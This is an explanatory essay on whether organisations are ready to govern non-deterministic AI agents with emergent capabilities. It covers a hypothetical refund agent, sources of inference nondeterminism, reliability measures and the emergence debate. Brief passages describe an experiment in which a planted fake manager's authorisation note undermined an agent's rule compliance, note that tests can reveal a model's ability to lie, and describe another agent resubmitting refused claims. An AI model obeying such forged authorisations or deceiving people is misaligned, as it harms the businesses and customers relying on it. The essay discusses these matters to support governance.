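# Are organisations ready to govern non-deterministic AI systems with emergent capabilities?

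## The question and the argument behind it

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to carry out work as well as to write text. For example, a system that answers a customer's complaint may also look up the order, change the record and issue a refund. AI governance within an organisation is how people keep such a system under control. They check it before it goes into use, limit what it can do while it runs, and are accountable for what it does. Many lawyers, auditors and researchers think that organisations do this badly, or cannot do it at all with their current methods.

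That argument depends mostly on two properties of current AI systems. The systems are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can lead to different outputs or actions. They can also have emergent capabilities, which are abilities that nobody predicted from earlier or smaller versions.

### The systems and the organisations that run them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program predicts a huge body of text well, and further training makes it better at following instructions. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, explains that nobody can read the finished numbers like a rulebook, so researchers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it and watching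 it in use.

An AI agent can also take actions. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), there is no agreed definition of an agent, but it usually has a model, written instructions, a memory and tools. Tools connect the agent to other software, so that it can write to a database or make a payment, for example. IMDA distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how far it sets its own steps. People often confuse the two, but an agent with a single tool can still have wide freedom over when to use it.

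Software agents have existed for decades, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model now does the reasoning and a tool interface carries out the result. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) centres its analysis on the difference between older workflow software, which calls other programs in a fixed order, and agents, which choose each call based on what they have observed so far. Memory widens this difference, because if an agent reads a doctored attachment, acts on it and stores it, the fault stays in the system and can affect later cases.

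A developer is an organisation that trains a model and supplies it to others, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system in its own work or services. Most of the argument about readiness concerns deployers. The EU AI Act draws the line a little differently. Its *Article 3* defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity. So a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model and runs it under its own brand could legally be both the agent's provider and its deployer without having helped train the model.

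### A refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a day. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to an employee. Only refunds above 200 euros need an employee's approval. A supplier owns the underlying model and updates it on its own schedule.

The agent can wrongly pay out at most 400,000 euros in a day, provided that the payment system enforces the limit and blocks a second payment on the same request. On an ordinary day, if the agent gets one request in a hundred wrong, the retailer wrongly pays or refuses 20 customers, and each case may be too small for anyone to notice.

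IMDA describes several degrees of human involvement, from approving every action to observing after the fact. The retailer lets its agent work by itself, and a person steps in only at critical points. IMDA gives a payment above a set amount as an example of such a point, but it also lists payments in general among the irreversible actions for which an organisation might require approval. In effect, the retailer has judged that below 200 euros the speed is worth the risk.

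Real companies have come close to this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer about refunds. Pinsent Masons' *AI governance gap ‘widening’, warns new white paper* cites the case as a warning. That chatbot only gave information, while the retailer's agent also moves the money. In a less dramatic case, the chief executive of Klarna conceded that the payments company had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service, and that quality had suffered (Fortune, 2025).

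### What it means to govern the agent

Before launch, someone has to approve the agent for this use, based on evidence that it applies the refund policy correctly. Someone also has to limit what it can do. The 200-euro ceiling could be a sentence in the agent's instructions or a rule in the payment system that rejects larger sums. IMDA advises organisations to prefer hard limits, such as the payment rule, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but cannot complete a payment that other software blocks.

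Once the agent is running, the retailer has to monitor it by logging every payment and setting alerts for odd patterns. IMDA recommends monitoring the human reviewers as well, since an employee who rarely overturns the agent's proposals may have stopped reading them. Someone must be able to stop the agent and know what will then happen to the day's remaining requests. An identifiable person or body also has to answer for the results. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for the agents' actions, however little of that behaviour anyone specified in advance.

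Readiness is the demonstrated ability to do all this for a particular system in a particular use. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) separates readiness from capability, since a capable agent can be unready and no amount of governance paperwork makes an incapable one ready. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) focuses on the institution, specifically public bodies. Even if the model is good enough, staff may lack training, or the law may forbid the data-sharing that the system depends on.

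Readiness also varies within an organisation, so asking whether a company as a whole is ready doesn't yield a useful answer. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, lets an agent resolve about 60% of its internal IT tickets without an engineer. These are requests such as password resets, where the company can undo any mistake. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which are production deployments and security changes.

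### What older software governance assumed

Programmers write the rules for conventional business software, testers check the program against them, and a manager approves the release. The program then behaves the same way until the next release. A refund program, for example, might contain a line of code that grants a refund on any return within 30 days, and an auditor can read that line.

Medical regulators have stated the underlying assumption most openly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a "locked" algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, reported that all the AI software the FDA had so far cleared as a medical device was locked, and that an algorithm that changed through use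 would probably need another review. The maker shows that the device is safe and effective at a single point in time. Locked algorithms can become outdated. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care* gives the example of one trained in 2018 to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, which cannot distinguish pneumonia from COVID-19. China's and Japan's regulators also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. The European rules suit devices that are static at certification, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes that any significant change to the algorithm requires a new assessment.

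Military procurement similarly uses Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that records how far engineers have developed and demonstrated a technology. Its designers had mainly hardware in mind. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI component can reach level 7, which means a prototype works in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

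The refund agent fits this tradition badly. Its model may be locked in one sense, since it need not learn from the retailer's customers. But the model can treat identical requests differently, and it changes whenever the supplier updates it. It also contains no readable rule that settles each case. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) explains that even with correct code, an agent can misinterpret what someone wants, select the wrong tool or lose track of the context.

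Outsiders can also change an AI agent's behaviour after launch. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) criticises existing governance frameworks for assuming that an agent's configuration at deployment settles its constraints. In its experiments, inserting a manager's note of authorisation while the agent was working could undermine compliance, and training could not fully prevent this. A refund agent, for example, will receive messages from strangers who claim that a manager has already approved their request.

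Some of what people now present as a new problem with language models is an old one that was easier to ignore with locked software. Gerke and colleagues argued in 2020 that approval could not be "one and done" even for a locked program, because the staff, habits and incentives around it change. They cited software that helps doctors find breast cancer on mammograms. Doctors who used it performed no better, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it. Gerke and colleagues suggested that a hospital should think of itself as hiring such a tool rather than buying one, and should keep assessing it as it would an employee. The law has also shifted, and the definition of an AI system in the European Commission's *Article 3* already allows that a system may adapt after deployment.

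### The argument for unreadiness

Set out as numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. The same input can lead to different actions, so one passed test shows little.
2. Systems gain abilities that nobody assessed at approval.
3. New versions spread faster than organisations can assess them.
4. Validation, human oversight and accountability, as organisations now practise them, cannot absorb this.
5. So organisations are not ready.

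Validation here means gathering evidence, before and during use, that a system is fit for a stated purpose. Premise 1 makes this harder. In the refund case, an agent that errs on one request in a hundred will pass a single test 99 times out of 100. Longer tasks are harder still to validate. An agent might fetch outside data, write a script to process it and hand the result to another agent, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that nobody could have specified the compliance implications of that path at design time. CFG adds that rewording a test question may change the answer. Strictly speaking, this is sensitivity to wording rather than non-determinism, since the input has changed, but a tester has to deal with both.

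Premise 2 rests on the fact that tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot show that it lacks one. CFG gives the example of lying. A single lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but a hundred tests without a lie do not rule out a lie in the next situation. Models therefore reach the market with abilities that testers missed and users later find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the related point that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. The premise does not distinguish abilities that arrive with a new model version from those that were present all along but emerged only when a customer phrased something oddly, and the retailer would need different precautions against each.

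People often support premise 3 with evidence about something else. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) contrasts governance frameworks, which take years to negotiate, with AI agents, which became an established way of using AI in roughly eighteen months. Lawmakers and standards bodies finished every binding framework in its comparison before agents emerged or while they were emerging. This is good evidence that rules lag behind technology, but weak evidence that a retailer cannot test a new model version before switching to it. Whether the retailer can do so depends on how much notice the supplier gives, how long the old version stays available, and how long a decent test takes.

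The argument depends most on premise 4, because organisations might still cope even if the first three were true. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) calls the main public frameworks largely static and says that agents need continuous oversight instead of one-time certification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and lacking in standardisation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* raises two difficulties with the natural remedy, which is to have a person approve each consequential action. The reviewer assesses one action at the moment the agent proposes it, and so may miss a violation several steps earlier. A reviewer with too much to read and too little time may also begin approving actions without properly checking them. IMDA recommends human approval at important checkpoints but accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow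 is impractical at scale.

The words "as organisations now practise them" make premise 4 a claim about current habits, which organisations can change, and leave open whether better practice would be enough. The conclusion is too general, because readiness depends on the particular system and how it is used. If the conclusion covers every deployment, it is false as long as one deployment, such as Dayos's password resets, is under control. A narrower claim about most deployments of agents that can move money or change important records would still be a serious charge, and evidence could support or weaken it.

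### Three answers

Some accept the argument that organisations are unready. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, and the consultancy Mozaic describe many companies as structurally unprepared, and EY (2026) concludes from a survey of senior AI executives that controls are not keeping pace with deployment. Decision-makers seem to agree. In a survey of 3,600 of them, covered by Pogorelec (2026) in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control.

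Others argue that existing risk management is enough if organisations extend it to AI. "The tools to govern AI responsibly already exist," said Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, referring to risk management, detection and incident response. He was presenting survey results that showed a widening gap between adoption and readiness, which is consistent with his claim because organisations can have adequate tools and fail to use them. IMDA similarly holds that familiar principles such as transparency and accountability still apply, but that organisations have to translate them into practice for agents.

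A more demanding answer is that no deployer can be ready alone, because developers and governments have the key knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a general lack of transparency and standardised safety practices around AI agents, and IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control. The retailer can log every refund its agent pays, but it cannot know what changed in the last update or what the supplier's tests found unless the supplier tells it.

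## What non-determinism is

The argument that organisations are not ready starts from non-determinism, which means that the same input can lead to different actions. Passing a test once therefore shows little. For example, a customer might send the refund agent the same message about the same order twice, and the agent might pay once and refuse once.

People often use "non-determinism" for other problems that can also occur in deterministic systems. An agent that refuses every valid claim for damaged goods is wrong, but its behaviour is repeatable. Opacity means that nobody can trace why a model gave an answer, though the model may give the same answer every time. Drift is a change over time, as when an agent gets worse because the retailer now sells things the agent handles badly. Sensitivity to wording means that requests with the same meaning, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end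 my plan", get different treatment.

### Random sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, software turns the scores into probabilities, and a program called a decoder picks a token. Most of the deliberate randomness in an AI system comes from that pick, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens in the vocabulary.

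Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through an example of this in *The Token Not Taken*, using a customer support agent with four possible next steps. They treat each step as a single token to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate to a person | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
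| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

If all 2,000 of the retailer's daily requests produced these scores, the agent would immediately deny about 38 of them at a temperature of 1 and about two at 0.5. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time.

The randomness is also artificial. A decoder gets its random numbers from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. With the same seed, model, context and hardware conditions, sampling produces the same answer.

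A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which action an agent takes. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that queries a database for "active" records on one run and for "active" and "pending" records on another. The two queries look almost the same, but everything the agent does next depends on which records come back.

### Rounding and server load

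Setting a model's temperature to zero does not always make it deterministic, though many people assume it does. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that this setting reduced the variation in ChatGPT's programs but did not remove it, and described the cause as still controversial.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. To use its processors efficiently, a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers store numbers with limited precision. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets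 0.1. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

The AI company tested this by giving a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

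*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors could also change a model's answers. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps over which an early rounding difference can grow. For the retailer, a borderline refund could therefore depend on how many other people were using the supplier's servers at that moment.

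### Updates and surroundings

Cloud providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling customers, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Strictly speaking, this is a change of system rather than non-determinism. But the retailer sees the same request produce a different decision under the same product name, and it may have no way to tell whether an update or chance caused the difference.

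An agent also reads order records, the date and the results of other programs, any of which may differ between two runs. Sometimes these differences should change the decision. If the policy allows returns within 30 days, the same message should get different answers on day 30 and day 31. So whether an agent counts as non-deterministic depends partly on what counts as its input. Nearly every useful agent is non-deterministic if the input is only the customer's message. If the input is everything the agent reads, differences in input explain much of the variation, and the retailer can trace them if it logged what the agent read.

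### Measuring it

Suppose that on one awkward kind of request the refund agent decides correctly with probability *p* = 0.9, independently each time. Researchers use three measures of how such an agent performs over repeated runs:

- pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* runs, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For eight runs it is 0.99999999.
- pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, which is *p*ᵏ. For eight runs it is about 0.43.
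- Outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which is 0.64 here. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it does each half of the time.

pass@k suits work where somebody can check several attempts and keep the best one, such as a programmer who runs each version of a program against tests. It is a poor guide to refunds, because the money leaves on the first attempt. pass^k is closer to what the retailer needs to know.

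Average accuracy hides these differences. Two agents can both get 90% of decisions right across ten equally common kinds of request. Agent A has a 90% chance of being right on every request, while Agent B is always right on nine kinds and always wrong on the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | almost 1 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

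Agent B is easier to govern, because once the retailer finds the tenth kind of request, it can send those cases to an employee. Until then, B fails the same group of customers every time, and asking again won't help them. Outcome consistency measures only repeatability, so an agent that was wrong nine times in ten would also score 0.64.

### The Princeton reliability study

The most detailed measurements come from Princeton University, where Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They presented the final version of their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

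The Princeton team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds, cancellations and changed bookings, and an agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

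Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the model had that setting, so that any variation would come from sources other than sampling. They also had another model reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further runs, they made a fifth of tool calls fail, for example with timeouts and server errors, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and a separate model checked the record for broken rules.

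Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. However, calibration, or how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

Outcome consistency barely improved. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their behaviour can vary more between runs.

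Progress has been uneven, as the individual results below show. They come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.329 | 0.359 |
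| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.728 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.936 |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model from a different company, so its row is only an illustration. The two OpenAI models make a fairer comparison. Between them, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and outcome consistency by about 0.03. Each task was run five times, and GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 means it passed some runs and failed others on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks.

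According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency, which also covers its sequence of actions and use of resources, is 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. The work of a refund agent with a few tools and a written policy is more like the tasks in τ-bench, so the retailer has some reason to expect the higher figure.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. Readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses (2*p* − 1)². Consistency figures from the preprint are therefore too low. The corrected figures are slightly too high, because five runs can miss an occasional failure. An agent with a true *p* of 0.9 would score 0.71 on average over five runs, rather than 0.64.

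Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. Their two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and the same models could give different results with other software around them. The model that judged rule-breaking can make mistakes. A temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in use, because operators often choose a higher setting to get better answers. The team could not set the temperature for reasoning models, so some of those models' variation may come from sampling, which makes them harder to compare with other models. The study doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8 or anything later. It is good evidence that consistency lagged behind accuracy up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how often a particular company's agent will contradict itself.

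### Could suppliers remove the variation?

One objection to the premise is that non-determinism is an engineering choice. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculation routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Others quickly adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

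Many systems still run without deterministic mode. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes cases in which the same prompt, at a temperature of zero, gives different results when run alone and when run in a batch. A company that runs its own model can switch deterministic mode on, but the retailer rents its model and has to take what the supplier offers. Hydari and Iqbal note that some suppliers let customers set a seed but promise only their best effort at repeatability, because the systems behind the service can change.

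A single test would not be enough even if the agent were fully deterministic. Determinism guarantees the same answer only to exactly the same input, and two customers with the same complaint rarely write the same message. A deterministic agent could consistently pay one and refuse the other. In the Princeton rewording tests, GPT-5.2 kept about 87% of its accuracy on τ-bench when the customers' requests were reworded, while GPT-5.5 kept all of it. On GAIA, the same kind of rewording caused pronounced drops for several models. So recent agents can cope well with rewording on structured tasks, but the retailer would have to test for that separately.

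Determinism is still useful for investigation. If the retailer has logged everything the agent read, engineers can replay a bad refund and find out whether the instructions, a tool or a new model version caused it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed seeds and deterministic settings for this purpose, though not for all live use. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against enforcing determinism at all.

Non-determinism is therefore partly fixable, but one passed test shows little even for a perfectly repeatable agent.

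### Employees vary too

Another objection is that organisations have always relied on people whose decisions vary. Two experienced employees may decide the same borderline refund differently, and nobody takes this to mean that the retailer isn't ready to employ people. Rabanser and colleagues did not test human staff on their refund tasks, so their results don't show whether agents vary more than employees do. On GAIA, people typically answer more than 90% of the questions correctly, which is high but not perfect.

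Much of the comparison with staff holds. Managers check a sample of their staff's work and limit what each person may approve. Both methods also work for an agent; for example, the 200-euro ceiling limits its authority. Hydari and Iqbal similarly advise organisations to measure success rates and types of failure over many runs, and to have software check consequential actions before they go through. These controls do not require identical behaviour, but they do require error rates to stay fairly steady and the damage from any one error to stay small.

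The comparison is weaker when every copy of the agent makes the same mistake. Suppose the retailer had 20 employees each handling 100 requests a day, and one of them misread the rule on discounted goods, which make up 5% of requests. That employee would get about five cases a day wrong. If the agent misread the same rule, it would get about 100 wrong, because every copy runs on the same model and instructions. A daily check of 100 random cases would include about five of the agent's mistakes and would probably miss all of the employee's. The retailer would therefore find the agent's error sooner, but it would have more customers to repay.

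Shared mistakes also weaken the usual remedy, a second opinion. If three agents were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time, but the vote would add nothing if all three misread the rule in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues warn that models often share training data and fail together. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that models from rival companies failed the same tasks in the same way, and that retrying produced the same wrong answer. Toloka sells AI data and testing services, so it has an interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with Rabanser and colleagues' warning.

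Employees can also ask for help when they are unsure. Agents do this less reliably, even though their calibration has improved. An agent's stated confidence can match its overall accuracy, at about 80% for example, without showing which cases it will get wrong. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying their failures. The retailer would therefore do better to decide in advance which cases go to a person, such as every refund above 200 euros, than to rely on the agent to refer the hard ones.

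Sanctions don't carry over to agents at all. An employee who keeps paying invalid claims may lose a bonus or a job, and that risk gives most people a reason to be careful, but an agent has no wages or career to lose. The retailer can rewrite the agent's instructions, reduce its permissions or switch it off, but any penalty has to fall on a person or a company.

Staff are also usually replaced one at a time, and new ones learn from those who stay. A model update replaces every copy of the agent at once, possibly overnight and without notice. Because the retailer's earlier sample checks were done on the old version, it has to measure the error rate again before it can rely on the new one.

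## What emergent capabilities are

An update can change what the refund agent can do, as well as how often it makes mistakes. This is the concern behind premise 2, that systems gain abilities nobody assessed at approval. People usually call such abilities "emergent", but they use the word for several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Four meanings

In the best-known definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As model size increases, scores stay near the level of random guessing and then climb well above it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the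 sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Others use "emergent" for a jump in ability that nobody predicted. Wei and colleagues treat this unpredictability as a consequence of their definition, because flat scores among small models give no sign of a later rise. They cite a language test called Word in Context, on which the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training method caused the failure. PaLM, a much larger model, later did better than chance without the redesign they had suggested. But an ability that small models lack need not be a surprise, because people may correctly forecast it.

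A latent capability is one that a model already has but that appears only with a new prompt, tool or setting. For example, researchers found that large models solved more maths problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps first, so anyone already using such a model gained an ability without any change to the model. Tools can have the same effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts and calls its tools. A new harness can therefore give an agent new abilities while the model stays the same.

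Finally, some behaviour arises only when several systems interact. Krakauer and colleagues' examples include flocking, in which each bird follows simple rules about its neighbours and the whole flock steers around obstacles. Something similar could happen to the retailer if a customer's own AI agent reworded and resubmitted every refused claim, and the refund agent treated each message as a new request. If the refund agent had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular invalid claim on each attempt, the claim would have a 57% chance of succeeding within eight attempts. Each agent would be doing what its owner approved, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

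It helps to reserve the term "emergent capability" for an ability that earlier or smaller versions lacked and that nobody predicted from them. The retailer can look for latent capabilities in its current agent, but it can look for emergent ones only when the new version arrives.

### The stricter sense in complexity science

Krakauer and colleagues object that most claims about language models have little to do with emergence as other sciences understand it. In their view, a system has emergent properties when a new, simpler description of it can predict its behaviour without the details underneath. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and mass, for example, without tracking each molecule. Nothing has to happen suddenly. They say the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

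- **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid change, such as freezing, produces one.
- **Compression:** the system itself works with a compressed picture of its data.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small set of building blocks that can encode the regularities in its data.
- **Generalisation:** abilities from one task carry over to different tasks.

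By this standard, researchers have to look inside a model to show emergence, because a leap in test scores is not enough. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last line, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call its sudden success emergent. One candidate for emergence is a small model that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to have formed an internal picture of the board. However, Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the model relies on this picture is weak.

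*Emergence* (2025), a survey across several sciences, is more favourable and credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a phase transition "concrete and rigorous". In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that language models' abilities are emergent in the same way as those of other complex systems. He says they come from many simple units working together, and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single units.

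Emergence in the stricter sense would make the refund agent easier to govern. If a simple description reliably predicted the agent's decisions, the retailer could rely on that description and ignore the billions of numbers inside the model. The argument that organisations are unready is instead about surprises, which are more likely when no such description exists.

### Can scoring create a jump?

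*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. With pass-or-fail scoring, an answer with one wrong digit counts the same as nonsense. If a correct answer is 30 tokens long and a model independently gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³⁰.

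| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

Someone who sees only the middle column may think that the ability came out of nowhere, but the last column shows errors falling steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size. Suppose a model's prediction error per token, or loss, falls smoothly with its number of parameters *N*, as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of one correct token is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), and the probability of *L* correct tokens in a row is exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)^α). Both probabilities rise smoothly with *N*, but for long answers the second stays close to zero until the model is large. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which they admit is not true, but the resulting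 curves look much like the published ones.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 would get about one answer in 800 fully right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept pass-or-fail scoring but used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also chose a pass mark that made abilities seem to emerge in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence.

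Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved with model size even among small models that scored near chance, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence were artefacts, and did not rule emergence out.

### Jumps that finer scoring does not remove

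Other researchers have found jumps in measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. It scored the models by accuracy, by the probability they gave the right option, and by the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. All three began to improve markedly once the training loss fell below a certain level.

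This appears to conflict with one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which the jumps of another model family, LaMDA, disappeared under the Brier score. But the two groups used different models and tasks, and one plotted scores against loss while the other plotted them against model size, so they may both be right about their own cases.

Some thresholds come from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. The scoring method cannot explain this kind of threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length.

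*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct look at how a jump happens. It studies Pythia, a set of small models with copies saved at many points in training. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

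At the same moment, the models learned new attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied these patterns into the version from just before the leap, that version gained most of the ability. This is evidence of a change inside the model as well as in its score. However, the models had at most 410 million parameters, and even a probability can hide gradual progress when it is close to zero.

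Scoring therefore explains many of the jumps that made emergence famous, but probably not all of them.

### Forecasting new abilities

A jump is less of a problem if someone can predict it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to predict how well a model could perform from the amount of computation used in its initial training. They collected scores from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks, fitted curves to the score that 98% of models with similar computation did not exceed, and checked the curves against later models.

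On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within two percentage points of the target. On hard maths problems, newer models kept beating the curve. Zhang and colleagues say a new kind of training method could raise the limit in other areas too. They also found that initial training left models well short of the limit in maths and in following instructions, but close to it on a test of knowledge. How well a model performs, especially in maths, therefore depends heavily on what its developer does after initial training.

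These forecasts help people plan a training budget, but they predict scores on known tests. A retailer could learn from them that next year's models will probably follow instructions better, but not whether its agent will start to write database scripts.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when small models would learn to continue repeated patterns during training. The 30 models differed only in their random starting point, and all of them learned to do this between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simpler internal mechanism, which looks back at the previous token, formed first and gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, by which time the jump had already begun.

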